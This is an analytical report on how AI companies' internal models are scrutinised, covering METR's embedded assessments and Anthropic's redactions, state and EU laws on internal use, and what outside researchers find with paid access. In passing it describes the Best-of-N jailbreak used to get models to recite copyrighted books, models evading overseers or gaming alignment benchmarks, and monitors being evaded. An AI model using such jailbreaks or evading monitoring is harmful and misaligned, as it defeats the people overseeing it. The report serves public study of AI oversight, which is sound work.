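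The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on some earlier agreements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments. METR acknowledges that it accepted compromises, including that a company could leave the project without METR telling anyone, until it approved the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about such changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says that some interesting supporting details were removed without any note.

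The term that lets companies leave silently is the more troubling one. If companies stay when a draft is favorable and leave when it is unfavorable, the published reports will make the industry look safer than it is, even if every sentence in them is true. Readers of this report know that four companies stayed to the end, but under these terms they would not know if a fifth had left.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

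METR's longest investigation so far took place at Anthropic alone, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* set out to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's work on AI. Bot Mutiny puts the effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. METR interviewed around fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The assessment is also the source of the chart behind the estimates of the release gap.

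Most of this work came before the October announcement of employee-like access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The assessment may therefore understate what the new terms will allow.

Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, those with a clear right answer. METR called it highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

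The main public evidence is the growth of scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But this result depends on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. The best models are also increasingly close to full marks on Anthropic's benchmarks.

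METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the causes simply add up, this can be written as

2.0 = 1.0 (the old pace) + 0.8 (due to AI) + 0.2 (due to everything else),

so that without AI's contribution Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a part in the acceleration of late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, though researchers at the company told METR of "signs of life".

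Lorica notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the assessment led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. AP (2026) reported the doubling on the day the assessment was published and described METR as "an independent monitoring group".

### What Anthropic removed

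Readers of METR's Anthropic assessment were relying more on METR's judgement than on its evidence because Anthropic, in METR's words, "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still share its broadest conclusions freely. In line with the approach to risk assessment it published on 14 October, it also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information.

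METR used this right in a table that sets out which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not. The evidence it could publish included the benchmark trend. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting more capability from the same computing power through better methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Since METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration, the estimates of algorithmic progress were presumably some of the most direct evidence of what was driving it. Readers also have to take the finding about bottlenecks largely on trust, although it is probably the one that matters most for the next year.

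Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, and not only a commercial one. A full account of which methods had doubled Anthropic's pace would help competitors double theirs, which people worried about the speed of AI progress should not want. But redactions will therefore tend to be heaviest on AI research, because evidence that AI is speeding up research often describes how to speed it up. By contrast, the Frontier Risk Report, which concerned whether agents could escape control, contained few redactions that METR thought important.

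It seems unlikely that Anthropic concealed a single decisive fact. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. Different analyses of the benchmarks gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. After seeing everything else as well, METR still considered anything from about 1.3 to 3 believable. The two ranges measure different kinds of uncertainty, but the redacted material did not settle the question for the people who read it.

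More readers would help most when the evidence is ambiguous, which is one reason Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants companies to publish the evidence itself. People METR never consulted have already made use of what Anthropic let it publish. For instance, two forum users estimated the release gap from METR's chart.

The agreements signed so far differ in what companies may remove and in what evaluators may say about it.

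| Arrangement | What the company may have removed | What readers learn about the removals |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted them only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended significantly on them |
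| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Apollo's terms on redactions look the best of the three for readers, but they also restrict what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. According to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. Conversations with staff are one of the main advantages of being inside a company, and METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on about fifteen of them. Under Apollo's terms, if a worried engineer described a problem, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

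### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges answers the question in the essay's title with a flat "No". The essay appeared in mid-September, before Anthropic had published its terms and before the assessment of its research was finished, so some of the essay's objections can be checked against what happened next.

One objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Gyges observes that METR's staff know this, and that Anthropic could have signed a contract giving a professional auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. The objection has proved partly right. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. Companies often ask the public to trust their commitment to safety, and this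 check would have put a number on Anthropic's. METR also acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that Anthropic would look terrible if it threw METR out after a critical report, because Amodei made the commitment in public and METR told the public about the dropped check. METR also doesn't depend on Anthropic alone, since it has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. These facts probably protect the arrangement as a whole better than they protect any one line of inquiry. A company that wants to avoid an awkward question can narrow the scope of the evaluation without expelling anybody, and accept a sentence or two of criticism in a long report.

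Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, and Gyges believes only a tiny fraction of them work directly on evaluating models, whereas Anthropic has thousands of employees and millions of users. In August, a month before the essay appeared, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so its main constraint may be a shortage of suitable people rather than money.

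Team size matters less for some tasks than for others. Two people found serious gaps in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks. Rare failures turn up only in very large numbers of sessions, but evaluators with access to a company's records can look for them without running those sessions themselves. At OpenAI, METR will be able to search training records and the monitoring records of misaligned behaviour for the run it is assessing. A handful of people would have to rely on AI tools to read so much material, and investigators of the Hugging Face attack found such tools unreliable. Six people also can't follow everything that thousands of employees do with a model, and what they examine depends on what they decide to ask for.

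Gyges objects most to METR's personal ties to the industry. METR has said that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. In its November assessment, METR disclosed that a member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

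Money is a related concern. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its work, but it accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. Gyges points out that these may be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces a connection to Anthropic through philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, funded the organisation from which METR emerged. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. None of this gives Anthropic control over METR, but a strict standard for auditors would probably rule out much of it.

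The evidence on whether these ties have softened METR's judgement is mixed, but METR has criticised Anthropic in a way that an organisation determined to please it would not have. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic Risk Report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its Opus 4.6 model automating research. METR said publicly that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that people read the original.

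But METR admits that its need for good relations with companies affected its Frontier Risk Report. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR attributes these omissions to the need to stay on good terms with the companies, though a careful author might have cut such claims anyway. A reader commenting on the summary wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

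So far, METR has mostly criticized Anthropic's evidence and reasoning. In both of its reviews of the company's case on automated research, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR concluded that a company should stop using its best model, which is when the public most needs an independent evaluator.

The May review also complicates the claim that deep access can replace public access. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. This came partly from METR's own evaluations and partly from the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. A lack of reports is evidence only if the public can use the model, so METR would not have had it for a withheld model and might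 have reached a different verdict.

Some improvements would not require a new law. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest, which would be cheap and would answer part of the criticism. Companies could also let a second team see the same redacted evidence and publish its own conclusion. Two teams from the same social circle might make the same mistakes, so the second should have different funders and preferably come from a different circle. At OpenAI, the four evaluators have mostly separate assignments, so each will usually be the only outsider who has seen the evidence for its findings.

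## The case for scrutiny that the law requires

METR can work inside Anthropic for as long as Anthropic allows it. During METR's longest assessment there, the company dropped one planned check and kept most of the best evidence from readers. Supporters of legal requirements argue that scrutiny isn't independent if the company being examined can refuse, narrow or end it. They want the law to make companies disclose what their strongest models can do and let outsiders check, whether or not the models are for sale.

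Voluntary access also provides no scrutiny of a company that never offers it. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei, who opened Anthropic to METR, as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since one company that defects is enough to put the public at risk. A willing company can also change its mind. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, as voluntary, and it brought three new versions into force between late April and early July 2026. Nobody outside the company had to agree to the changes, though they may all have been improvements.

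Other dangerous industries face legal scrutiny even of their internal work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Kwon and Casper, points out that US nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and that drug companies must send the Food and Drug Administration detailed trial plans before they test a drug. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) looked at pesticides, new chemicals and dangerous biological agents, and found rules on risk evaluation and on who may use a substance internally. They already expected that AI companies might sell their best models less to gain an advantage, and that some models might only ever be used internally. They proposed that companies give government agencies a document on each model's capabilities, tests and safeguards before using it internally, which would inform officials but not the public.

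### Evidence before verification

An auditor can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be proved false. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks most of what AI companies say about loss of control (AI systems escaping human direction) is too vague for that. If a company said that its monitors review every action of every agent, an auditor could check the records, but there is no comparable way to check a statement that the risk is very low. Cotra also says that no company's public claims cover all the important questions, and that the available tests are weak. For instance, companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether a model with a good score is well behaved or has learned in training to game such benchmarks.

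Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to work more like scientists than auditors. They would form hypotheses about the risk, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible so that readers can judge it themselves. She calls this approach "evidence transparency" and gives three reasons for it.

One argument for legally required scrutiny is that it would help companies learn from each other. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to exchange detailed information in private, so they rely on what others publish. Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who read other companies' risk reports for help with practical problems such as monitoring, but the reports are rarely detailed enough to help much.

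Evidence transparency would also let scientists outside the industry take part in setting safety standards, which is hard now because they know so much less than the companies. A catastrophe would hurt these scientists as much as anyone, but they gain much less than company staff from moving fast, so Cotra expects them to weigh safety against speed differently.

Her last reason is that if evaluators inspect a company and report only a verdict, nobody can tell whether they investigated properly. The company can then more easily get away with choosing evaluators who are friendly to it.

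Verification and evidence transparency could lead to quite different laws. A legislature that wanted verification could have a licensed auditor read a confidential file and publish a certificate. That would achieve little of what Cotra wants, because everyone else would know no more than before, and if the claims in the file were vague, the certificate would be vague too. A law based on her argument would set out what companies must measure and publish. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, as she accepts, but they could form their own view on the difficult scientific questions.

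Her standard is hard to meet. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, has an appendix on its methods but leaves out the prompts and the code. The standard also suits some subjects better than others. Publishing a good way to monitor agents makes everyone safer, but evidence about AI research is much harder to publish, as Anthropic's redactions showed. Some confidential channel to an official body seems unavoidable for that evidence.

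### What the law requires now

California, New York and the European Union all have laws that can reach a model its developer uses but doesn't sell.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the thinking behind it. Because AI changes so fast, lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave the public unprotected if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that the government can use to check their claims and write better rules later. This is close to Cotra's idea, except that much of the evidence on internal use goes only to the state.

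The law counts a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party, and the developer must then publish a transparency report. Anthropic's partner programme for Mythos Preview seems to meet that definition, but the six weeks of staff use before it would not. Large developers must also publish a general safety plan, called a framework, that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades its overseers. They must review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

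California's law also requires these companies to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months or on another written schedule, according to the policy tracker PolicyRisk. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law, according to the bill's digest on Plural. The public can therefore read how a company says it handles internal risk in general, but not what it concluded about a particular model. A company may redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets and security, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later find out what was removed.

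New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, has provisions on internal use nearly identical to California's. Its main addition is a register of developers. A large developer must file a statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and must renew the statement every two years. The same office receives the quarterly summaries. The Act covers only models with some connection to New York, and it lacks California's whistleblower protections.

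The EU's AI Act takes more interpretation, and nobody has yet tested the readings that would apply it to internal models. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and normally start when a company places a model on the EU market. A Code of Practice sets out how the companies that sign it should comply. An internal model can still come under the Act if the company builds it into an AI system. "Putting into service" a system includes supplying it for one's own use. Under a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, a company that builds its own model into a system it puts into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Staff can rarely do much with a model until the company has connected it to tools and internal systems, so Kwon and Casper think this would cover most models in real internal use. The Act exempts systems made only for scientific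 research, but they think a company that uses a model to speed up its commercial development should not qualify for the exemption.

It is also unclear what the company would then have to report. Kwon and Casper say that regulators would mainly get a framework, a high-level description of the company's processes, because the Code requires the more detailed Model Report only for a model placed on the market. That is hard to reconcile with the recital, which would treat an internal model as if it were on the market. Maheshwari and colleagues read all three regimes as requiring reports on the risks of internal use, and have written a common standard for those reports. Under that standard, a company would produce a report whenever it started to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that the model was safe to use. Until a regulator or court decides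 which reading is correct, a company has some room to choose the one that requires less reporting.

| Law | When it covers internal use | What the company reports | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Internal use by a large developer; review required before "extensive" use | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | The general framework, and a transparency report once a third party gets the model |
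| RAISE Act (New York) | The same, if the model has a connection to New York | The same summaries, plus a registration statement | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The same |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | On one reading, when a company puts the model to its own use in the EU | A framework and serious incidents; a detailed Model Report if the model counts as on the market | EU regulators | Little, since these documents are written for regulators |

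Companies can publish more than this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document that METR reviewed, has sections on unreleased models and on the review before internal deployment, and a detailed appendix on how the company monitors internal use. But Anthropic largely decides what goes into such a report and which parts readers can see.

California began adding outside checks in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. The bills set up a state-recognised system of AI auditors and independent verification organisations (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). The system will take time to start, because the responsible agency's deadlines for the groundwork are in May and December 2027 (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). The order also called for advice on whether large developers should have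 to embed verifiers on site and have their safety reports independently verified.

The resulting recommendations, which are not yet law, came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, baseline standards that the state would set instead of the companies, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

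### Models that would slip through

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws and in a proposed federal one. Each would let a different kind of model escape.

The scope of SB 53 and the RAISE Act is unclear because neither defines "extensive" internal use. Suppose a company gives a new model to twenty researchers, who spend four months using it to plan the training of the next one. The company could call this research, decide that twenty people are not extensive use, and skip the review. Outsiders can't tell whether internal use of the unreleased version of Claude that proved the Riemann hypothesis counted as extensive.

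The attack on Hugging Face exposed a similar problem. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI was still testing the models internally and that the attack fell outside California's disclosure rules. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack and has since asked the state to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls its failure to cover the attack a mistake. By contrast, Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, concludes that the attack was reportable under the EU's AI Act, but warns that future ones may not be.

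The second gap concerns models that keep changing after they are assessed. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on the company's own code, giving it new tools and connecting it to other agents. By March the model may be able to do far more. But the company decides which changes are big enough to report, and may have judged each of these too small. It can also split one assessed model into several versions for different jobs. The EU's Code ties reassessment to changes such as extra tools or more computing power, which is better than a fixed timetable. But the company still judges whether its earlier safety case holds.

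Quarterly summaries are slow compared with the pace of AI development in 2026. One estimate from METR's chart suggests that the scores of Anthropic's models rise about 29 points a year. At that rate, they rise about 7 points between summaries, which is more than the 5-point average lead that the company's best internal model had over its best public one. A model could enter internal use, help build its successor and become obsolete before the next summary was due.

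The third gap is that regulators may not know a model exists. The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but the department would first have to know which developer to ask. A company could use a powerful model purely for its own research for years, in breach of the Act, and probably no one would find out unless an employee reported it. The bill also bans non-compliant deployment, but that ban applies only once a model leaves the developer's custody. New York can use its register to see which companies to ask, but not which models they have. When companies do report, both states get summaries without the underlying data, and these laws give them no way to check the summaries.

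Kwon and Casper suggest that legal duties should depend on what a model does, such as whether it does work the company relies on, rather than on whether the company calls it research. Regulators would still have to rely on the company's description of that work. A threshold based on how much computing power the company uses to run the model would be easier to verify, but it would be a cruder measure of risk.

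### What Amodei's outline would add

Amodei's outline for legislation, quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would narrow all three gaps. A company would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it and again before using it internally. The assessment would cover the model's alignment and the company's monitoring and security. The company would have to tell the public about any serious incident the model caused, and share the most sensitive information with independent evaluators or regulators. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would also have to test the models for risks including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.

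A duty that starts with training or internal deployment avoids disputes over what counts as "extensive" use, and mandatory testing gives the state something better than a company's summary. But the outline depends on the word "new", and a model that improves through months of small changes may never count as new unless the law says how much change makes it so. The outline would also do more for verification than for evidence transparency, since only evaluators or regulators would see the most sensitive evidence.

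Under the outline, the government could block internal training or use as well as commercial releases. Amodei wants a defined procedure for this, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland's AI Futures Project supports the power, but Lifland thinks contested judgement calls will be hard to avoid while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Cotra's problem recurs here with higher stakes, because an official who wants to stop a company from using its best model will need evidence that stands up to a challenge.

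Congress may not pass anything like this soon. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed. WilmerHale notes that top AI executives met the president in late September and endorsed industry self-regulation. For now, new duties seem more likely to come from the states.

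### Objections to a legal duty

Companies worry that disclosure would give away trade secrets. Confidential reporting largely addresses this when only officials read the reports. Kwon and Casper note that regulators in banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals see commercial secrets without publishing them. Confidential reporting does not help with evidence transparency, which is meant to let rivals and strangers read the evidence. A law that required publication would need exceptions, and companies would have an interest in interpreting them broadly.

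An office that held detailed reports on every company's best internal models would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Publishing details of how a company monitors its models could also help them evade that monitoring, because models learn from public text. The brief summaries that California collects probably contain little that a spy could use, but the risk would grow as regulators asked for more detail.

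The cost of inspection looks manageable. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States, so a regulator repeating METR's assessment at each one every quarter would need about ten people. Computing and secure offices would add to the cost. A badly drafted law could cost companies far more if it made researchers file paperwork for every small experiment.

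Paper compliance, in which a company produces the required documents and changes nothing else, is more worrying. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had this concern in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take. The company favoured transparency rules at that stage because early laws could have created "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and missed the real dangers.

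Even a transparency law may not get the documents published. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control, and may have broken California's law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could complain only because both the commitment and the models were public. If a company never submitted a confidential summary about a withheld model, nobody outside the state government would notice.

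Officials may also be unable to judge what they receive. The Institute for Security and Technology raises this problem with a proposal to require that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate systems before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, so the requirement would be only as effective as the centre's staff and tools allowed. California has the same difficulty. Lawmakers there want mandatory audits but are still learning what evaluators do, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Ziosi and colleagues say the state needs to build its capacity for evaluation. One of those colleagues has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries, and two other contributors to their report went to Anthropic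 and OpenAI.

Lack of expertise is probably the most serious of these objections, because a regulator that cannot tell a good report from a bad one may reassure the public without good reason. This is a reason to hire evaluators before the reports pile up, and perhaps to let outside scientists read more of them.

### The facts in dispute

Supporters of public release, of invited evaluators and of legal duties disagree partly about values, such as how much risk of misuse the public should have to bear. They also make different assumptions about three questions of fact.

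1. *Do invited experts find what the public finds?* Patel's rule would expose people to misuse for the sake of what public use reveals. If a few evaluators with deep access would have found nearly all of it anyway, the law should require access and leave the decision to release alone. If ordinary researchers and customers keep finding things that the experts missed, access for a few cannot make up for withholding a model.

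2. *Do failures come to light without users?* The attack on Hugging Face had an outside victim who could have raised the alarm. A model that quietly spoils an experiment on its developer's own computers has none. If staff and monitoring records reliably reveal such failures, a duty to report them could work well. If they don't, even an honest company will send the government reports that leave out the worst problems.

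3. *What happens when the owner of the evidence decides who sees it?* People who defend voluntary access expect a company's reputation to keep it honest. Those who want legal duties expect unfavourable results to go missing, even if nobody tells a lie. Embedded evaluators have been at work in AI companies for only a few months, which is too short a time to tell. Drug companies controlled the results of their own trials for decades.

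## What independent researchers find when they can buy access

A researcher with an ordinary paid account can test a commercial model without asking permission. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that most outside assessments of AI still rely on public products and information, and call such work "valuable but insufficient".

Whether invited evaluators could replace that work depends on what outsiders have contributed. Sometimes an outsider notices a problem nobody else was looking for. In other cases, the outsider only checks a company's figure, or is the only person free to publish something several others could have found.

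### Whole books from models on sale

In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether four models then on sale would recite copyrighted books (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the reply reproduced at least 60% of the target passage in one unbroken run, they kept asking for more until the model refused, it reached the end or the budget ran out.

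Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers used a crude jailbreak called Best-of-N, which sends many scrambled versions of one request, with odd capitals or symbols in place of letters, until one gets through. They then measured how much of the book the models had reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word passages. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows.

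| Model | Scrambled requests needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so these results can't be used to rank them. They are also among the more striking results, as the researchers tried eleven books still in copyright and most experiments recovered 10% or less.

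An invited evaluator could easily have done this work, because it requires only the model's answers. Companies also test for memorisation themselves, but the usual test, in both academic work and companies' release reports, could miss a model's ability to recite a novel. It gives the model 50 tokens of a text (a token is a word or part of one) and checks whether the model produces the next 50.

It is less clear that anyone would have invited an evaluator to look. The arrangements that AI companies have announced so far mostly concern catastrophic risks, and copyright is a very different problem. The result was also awkward for the companies, which were defending lawsuits over their training data. In two US cases, as Ahmed and colleagues note, the judges remarked that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their works. A company with the right to redact commercially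 sensitive information would have been tempted to use it here. Without public access, the researchers could probably still have used the technique, but they might not have been free to choose the question or publish the answer.

### A leaderboard with hidden entries

Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, and companies advertise high scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 to see which models were appearing under aliases.

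"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks AI models, let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

Choosing the best score is an advantage even if all the versions are equally good. A measured score is a model's true score plus some luck, because a different set of voters would have produced a slightly different number. If a company submits N versions and keeps the highest score, then on average

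E[max(score 1, ..., score N)] > E[score of a single version],

and the difference grows with N. To see this on the live site, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Each score had a margin of error of around 20 points, so a 17-point gap between identical copies could easily arise by chance. But a company that can withdraw the lower score benefits from that chance variation. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score roughly 20 points too high.

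Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the result. That interest also led them to investigate, after they noticed that the site was showing one of Cohere's models less often than competing models. Some of their data came from Cohere's own participation.

An evaluator embedded at Meta could perhaps have found the 27 versions in internal records, given a reason to search. Outsiders could find them because the private tests took place on a public website. If Meta had instead tested 27 versions of a withheld model on its own benchmarks and reported the best score, it would have left no such trace, and outsiders would not have discovered the tests.

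### Checking a company's number

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems compiled by Epoch AI. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public the same day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had the solutions to all but a holdout set. Outsiders had good reason to want an independent test, but they could not buy the model.

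Independent researchers had to wait four months to test o3. OpenAI put it on sale in April 2025, and within days Epoch published its own result of about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, took the discrepancy with OpenAI's figure as a reason to scrutinise AI benchmarks closely.

The two scores could differ without OpenAI having made up its figure. Epoch said the two tests may have used different sets of problems, 180 in one and 290 in the other. Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* also quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another benchmark and had tested o3 before its release. The foundation said the o3 on sale was a different model, tuned for use in products, and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee likewise said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use.

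Epoch's test therefore showed how good the product was, but not whether the December claim had been true. Part of the explanation for the difference between the two scores came from ARC Prize, an invited tester that had seen the earlier version when most outsiders had not. If OpenAI had never sold o3, 25.2% would have remained the only figure.

Epoch was also free to publish results OpenAI might not like, even though OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch said in its statement on the funding that it can evaluate any model and publish what it finds.

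### Repeating a study on newer models

Public accounts also let researchers repeat old studies on new models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) returned to a problem that Spracklen and others had measured on models from 2024. Models that write code sometimes tell programmers to install a software package that doesn't exist. An attacker can then create a malicious package with that name.

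The new study tested five models from four providers during one week of April 2026. Its title indicates that the models now differ less from each other but that the danger remains. The researchers recorded the version name that each provider returned, as well as refusals, which ranged from 1.27% of requests for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 31.51% for GPT-5.4-mini. Refusals matter because a model that declines nearly a third of requests has fewer opportunities to invent a package.

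An invited team could run the same test on a withheld model with the company's permission, but it would find it harder to run it on four competitors' models in the same week and publish the scores side by side. Unlike a customer, it has a relationship with each company to protect. METR examined four companies at once in early 2026, but it tried not to invite comparisons between them.

Results can be hard to replicate even for models on sale, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. The April study could access DeepSeek's model only through a general label, "deepseek-chat", which may not always refer to the same version. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an outside audit of a language model that runs on users' devices, may also be hard to replicate, because its logs did not record which build the researchers tested and an update could change the results.

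Companies also withdraw models. By late November 2025, less than three months after the book experiments and before the paper was out, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its app. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that independent replication requires continued access to the same model after newer ones have replaced it. Neither customers nor invited evaluators can currently count on that access.

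### What customers cannot find

A fair comparison has to include discoveries that customers could not have made, such as the weaknesses that two invited testers found in OpenAI's monitoring. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which teams tried to discover a hidden objective trained into a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not.

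Customers also have to test with the safeguards on, so a low score on a dangerous task may mean only that the model refused or that a filter blocked the answer. Charnock and colleagues warn that request limits can leave a tester with too little data for a statistically sound result.

The benefit of deeper access to a model depends on the question being asked. Goyal and colleagues measured this by training small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. For each kind, they varied the depth of the probe's access to the model, the number of queries it could use and the probe's size, which they used as the measure of computing power.

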